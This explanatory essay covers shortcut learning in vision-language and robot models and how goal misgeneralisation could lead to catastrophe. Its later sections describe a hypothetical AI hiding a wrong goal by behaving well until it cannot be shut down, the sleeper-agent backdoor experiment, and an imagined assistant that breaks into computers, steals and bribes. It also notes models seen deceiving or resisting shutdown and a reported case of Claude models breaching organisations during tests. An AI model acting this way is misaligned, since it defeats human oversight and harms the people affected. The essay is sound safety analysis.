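*SwordBench* (2026) describes a 2024 test called CounterAnimal, which uses photographs of 45 kinds of animal on usual backgrounds and on unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, did well on the usual backgrounds but much worse on the unusual ones.

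In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for similar weaknesses in 15 newer models. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures, all of which the model GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a misleading feature might explain, such as mistaking a walker with ski poles for a skier. For each feature, the researchers generated ten pictures that included it and ten that did not. They kept the 124 features that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points.

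OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly but only 50.0% of those about generated pictures with a misleading feature. Guessing would have scored 40.7%. The gap overstates the general problem, because the researchers chose features that caused errors and took the ordinary questions from other pictures. The 124 cases also came from a pool of 55,911 questions, so such errors may be rare overall. They could still be frequent on a farm where a neighbour walks a husky through the snow every day. Most of the developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

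Warning GPT-4o about misleading features helped somewhat, raising its score on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%. Further training helped more. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on pictures with some of the misleading features, and its accuracy on original pictures with other misleading features rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something about avoiding shortcuts in general. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, apparently because it had been using shortcuts to get some of them right.

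*ORIC* (2025) made a smaller but cleaner comparison. It took 50 questions about whether an object was in a picture, kept the pictures, and replaced the object in each question with one that clashed with what the scene suggested. Four models that had done well on the original questions struggled with the new ones.

A system can also have the concept of a husky and still fail to recognise one. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a device in the field, as the robot's might have to. They named the right species only 37–44% of the time, though they named the right order, a much broader group, 77–80% of the time. Wolves and dogs belong to the same order, so a model could get the order right and still mistake a husky for a wolf. The models identified mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time, mostly because they confused the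 deer with a close relative.

Matching scenery can mislead larger models too. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. The researchers chose pairs of different animals that matched in pose, lighting and background, and 17 of the models did worse than chance, as did a specialist model built for the task. The result shows that models can treat similar pictures as evidence of the same animal. However, picking the most similar pairs made such errors likely, and telling two zebras apart is a different task from telling a dog from a wolf.

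The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from a narrower system. The African classifier that Fergus tested identified the species correctly in 89.4% to 91.3% of pictures from desert, savanna and woodland, so it probably did not depend on the scenery of any one habitat. Careful training on the right animals may therefore help the farmer more than a system's general knowledge, although such a classifier cannot take instructions.

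### Robots that can take instructions

Many robot builders now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. If the farmer types "never shoot a dog", the instruction goes into the same network that aims the rifle. Whether it protects the husky depends on how much it influences the movements the network produces.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on simulated tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. New backgrounds did little harm to the best models. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 92.4%, but that of π0, another widely used model, fell from 94.2% to 78.5%. Moving the camera reduced π0's success rate much further, to 15.8%.

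The models followed new instructions poorly. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. A robot like this might ignore the farmer's order to spare dogs because its training never required it to use instructions.

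Systems have improved since then. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites average success rates on the same test of 85.7% for π0.5, a successor to π0, and 83.9% for VLANeXt. VLANeXt's developers chose its design by trying many versions and keeping what scored best on this test, so its score may overstate its ability. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after objects had changed places, while π0 and OpenVLA never succeeded.

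But averages can hide the failures that matter most. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave a familiar movement correct, such as rewording the instruction, from changes that call for a new movement, such as swapping two objects. π0.5 and another model did worse on every change that called for a new movement. In 381 runs designed to reveal what π0.5 did instead, it performed a familiar behaviour in 69%, followed the new requirement at least roughly in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%.

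In most of the failures, therefore, the robot reached skilfully for the wrong object. In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot used its camera to adjust its reach to the shifted position, but it went for the object standing where its target had been.

### Why the robots follow the scenery

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, as instructed. In all 400 training runs, the researchers made the background brown for the left-hand task and white for the right-hand task, which created a shortcut much like the snow behind the wolves. They then swapped the backgrounds and recorded whether the robot obeyed the instruction, reached with the arm paired with that background in training, or did neither.

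They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a small added program is trained to guess the task from the robot's visual features, while the visual part of the robot is trained to make those guesses fail. This keeps the visual features shifting, so the instruction becomes the more stable indicator of the task.

| Model | Success, usual backgrounds | Success, swapped backgrounds | Followed the background |
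|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, scrubbed | 95% | 86% | 0% |
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0, scrubbed | 85% | 62% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5, scrubbed | 57% | 39% | 39% |

With the usual backgrounds, all three unscrubbed models performed equally well. When the backgrounds were swapped, π0 and π0.5 followed the background every time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it hardly ever completed the task either, so its failures were closer to breakdowns. A version of SmolVLA without earlier practice at robot movements followed the background every time, which suggests that the practice had helped. General ability was a poor guide to whether a model would take the shortcut. In a related test with camera angles, the robot built on the vision-language model with the best benchmark scores often took it.

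Scrubbing also worked on a real robot. Before scrubbing, one model followed the colour of a cup and a towel in the background in every crossed trial, and afterwards it did so in none. However, the researchers trained each real-robot model only once, and every experiment involved just two tasks. They also set the strength of the scrubbing by checking how each model behaved in crossed cases, which the wolf robot's makers could not do for a shortcut they had not discovered.

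Experiments with planted backgrounds show only that modern robots can learn shortcuts, but large collections of robot data contain shortcuts that nobody planted. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined the Open X-Embodiment collection, which has more than a million recorded runs. Different groups contributed separate parts, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Three models trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in another part.

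Xing and colleagues measure the problem with normalised mutual information, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much one thing reveals about another. If two equally large parts of a collection share no scenes and no tasks, its value is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of the scenes and tasks within each part. Suppose one part contains only wolves in a single snowy valley and the other only dogs on a single farm. C is then 0, and the measure is 1. With eight equally common scenes in each part, C is 6, and the measure falls to 0.4.

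But each scene still identifies the animal perfectly, so the shortcut is now harder to learn but still available. To remove it, the two parts have to overlap. In a test on a real arm, π0 had learned to choose its task by the camera angle, and it succeeded in only 20% of crossed cases. Adding runs with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75%. A test in simulation increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave every task its own angle, and the model tested there failed completely in crossed cases.

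Chen and colleagues had a similar result with another real robot arm. They used the same number of demonstrations, but recorded and paired them so that one instruction required different movements in different layouts. Success at new positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. In their first attempt in simulation, success on ordinary tasks had fallen from 94% to 24% because the paired scenes looked too much alike. Similarly, photographs of wolves and huskies in the same snow would help the wolf-killing robot only if its camera could show the difference between the animals.

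### When better knowledge helps the wrong goal

More knowledge and better training data would help a robot that mistakes dogs for wolves. According to Ngo and colleagues, they could have the opposite effect on a robot with a wrong goal. A planning agent like PlaNet predicts the results of its actions and scores them. Better predictions should reduce its capability failures, but if the scores favour the wrong results, better predictions help the agent reach them.

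Take the robot that recognises dogs but shoots whatever approaches the sheep, and compare it with one that means to shoot only wolves but mistakes 2% of dogs for them. Suppose 990 dogs pass the farm, 100 of them approach the flock, and half of all shots hit. One upgrade cuts the share of dogs mistaken for wolves to 0.2%. Another predicts where an animal will run next, so that 95% of shots hit. On average, the robots kill this many dogs:

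| | No upgrade | Better recognition | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes 2% of dogs for wolves | 9.9 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| Shoots whatever approaches the sheep | 50 | 50 | 95 |

Better recognition saves nine in ten of the dogs that the robot with the wrong belief would have killed, but it doesn't save any from the robot with the wrong goal. Better prediction makes both robots deadlier. Whether the danger shrinks therefore depends on which ability improves. Ngo and colleagues make only the narrower claim that better prediction could make a wrong goal worse.

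A very capable robot might work out what the farmer wants, but Ngo and colleagues argue that this would not make it adopt his goal, because a system does not choose its goals. Training selects goals that earn a high score and are easy to learn, and a wrong goal can meet both conditions.

The robot might also learn good goals that restrain the bad one, but these could leave gaps. For example, if it has learned never to fire at an animal on the neighbour's path, a robot that plans well could wait until the husky steps off and then fire. Ngo and colleagues expect gaps like this to matter more as systems become able to find more ways to reach a goal.

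### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

The scheduling assistant that kept booking restaurants during the pandemic is the mildest of three hypothetical cases that Shah and colleagues use to connect goal misgeneralisation with catastrophe. The absence of a pandemic is one of many features of the world that stay fixed during training, along with cheap clean water and the absence of a major war. In a world with many powerful AI systems, a change in one of these features could make a few systems fail, and their failures could change the world further and make other systems fail.

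Two very capable systems could behave identically in training even if one has the intended goal and the other does not. The second can predict that people will shut it down if it misbehaves, so it behaves well for as long as they are able to. Even perfect feedback cannot favour the first system, because both behave the same way. Ngo and colleagues add that good behaviour would protect the hidden goal, since high scores make training less likely to change that goal and people more willing to deploy the system.

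The most extreme case is a hypothetical programming assistant that has learned to make people click the button that accepts its code. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. Once the assistant can act unnoticed, it breaks into other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call this story speculative and "quite implausible" as written, but they know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

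The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this route. Researchers have repeatedly produced systems that competently pursue a wrong goal in games, and the robots that carried out familiar tasks against instructions behaved similarly. There is partial evidence that a system could tell training from use. Ngo and colleagues found that the 2023 model GPT-4 made no errors in judging whether news articles could have been in its training data, but recognising that training has ended would require more than this ability.

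Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly when a date in their input indicated deployment. This behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. So good behaviour that depends on the situation can persist once a model has learned it, but the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce it.

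The claim that a hidden goal would lead to catastrophe is conjecture. Mathematical results and small experiments suggest that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help a system achieve many different goals, but they do not establish that a system could overpower everyone who tried to stop it.

### Does learning from people produce human goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. They argue that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something people would consider worthless.

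Carlsmith is less pessimistic in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote in his own name shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. Like Armstrong's critics, he thinks training on human writing helps. It gives language models concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on, so their goals are more likely to be built from those concepts. Evolution could not build human goals from the concept of genetic fitness, because people lacked that concept until recently. Carlsmith also thinks that people who treat each case of bad behaviour as a warning should learn from the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

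Carlsmith accepts that Armstrong's reply could still apply, since a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. The robots in the background experiment showed this on a small scale. Their language models could represent "left" and "right", but the colour behind the cube determined which arm moved. This is weak evidence about the goals of large language models, because the robots learned only two tasks from a few hundred runs. The experiment does show that, after later training, a system can have useful knowledge that doesn't influence what it does.

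Carlsmith argues more convincingly that safety may not require fully human goals. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Likewise, a system that follows instructions and refuses dangerous actions could be safe even if its reasons were odd. A wolf-killing robot could be safe without sharing the farmer's affection for dogs if it reliably held fire in doubtful cases.

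He considers this position uncomfortable. He has seen models willing to deceive people or resist shutdown, though mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He also thinks strange goals would make a system's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such goals in systems smarter than people.

### Software agents that reached real targets

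Software agents already act outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The faulty set-up was one cause, but it does not by itself show what went wrong in the models. If they took the organizations' real systems for test targets, they had a wrong belief, like a robot that takes a husky for a wolf. If they recognised that the systems were real and off limits but continued anyway, that would point to a wrong goal. If their instructions covered the real systems, they may have done what the evaluation asked. In all three cases, less capable models would have been less likely to breach the systems.
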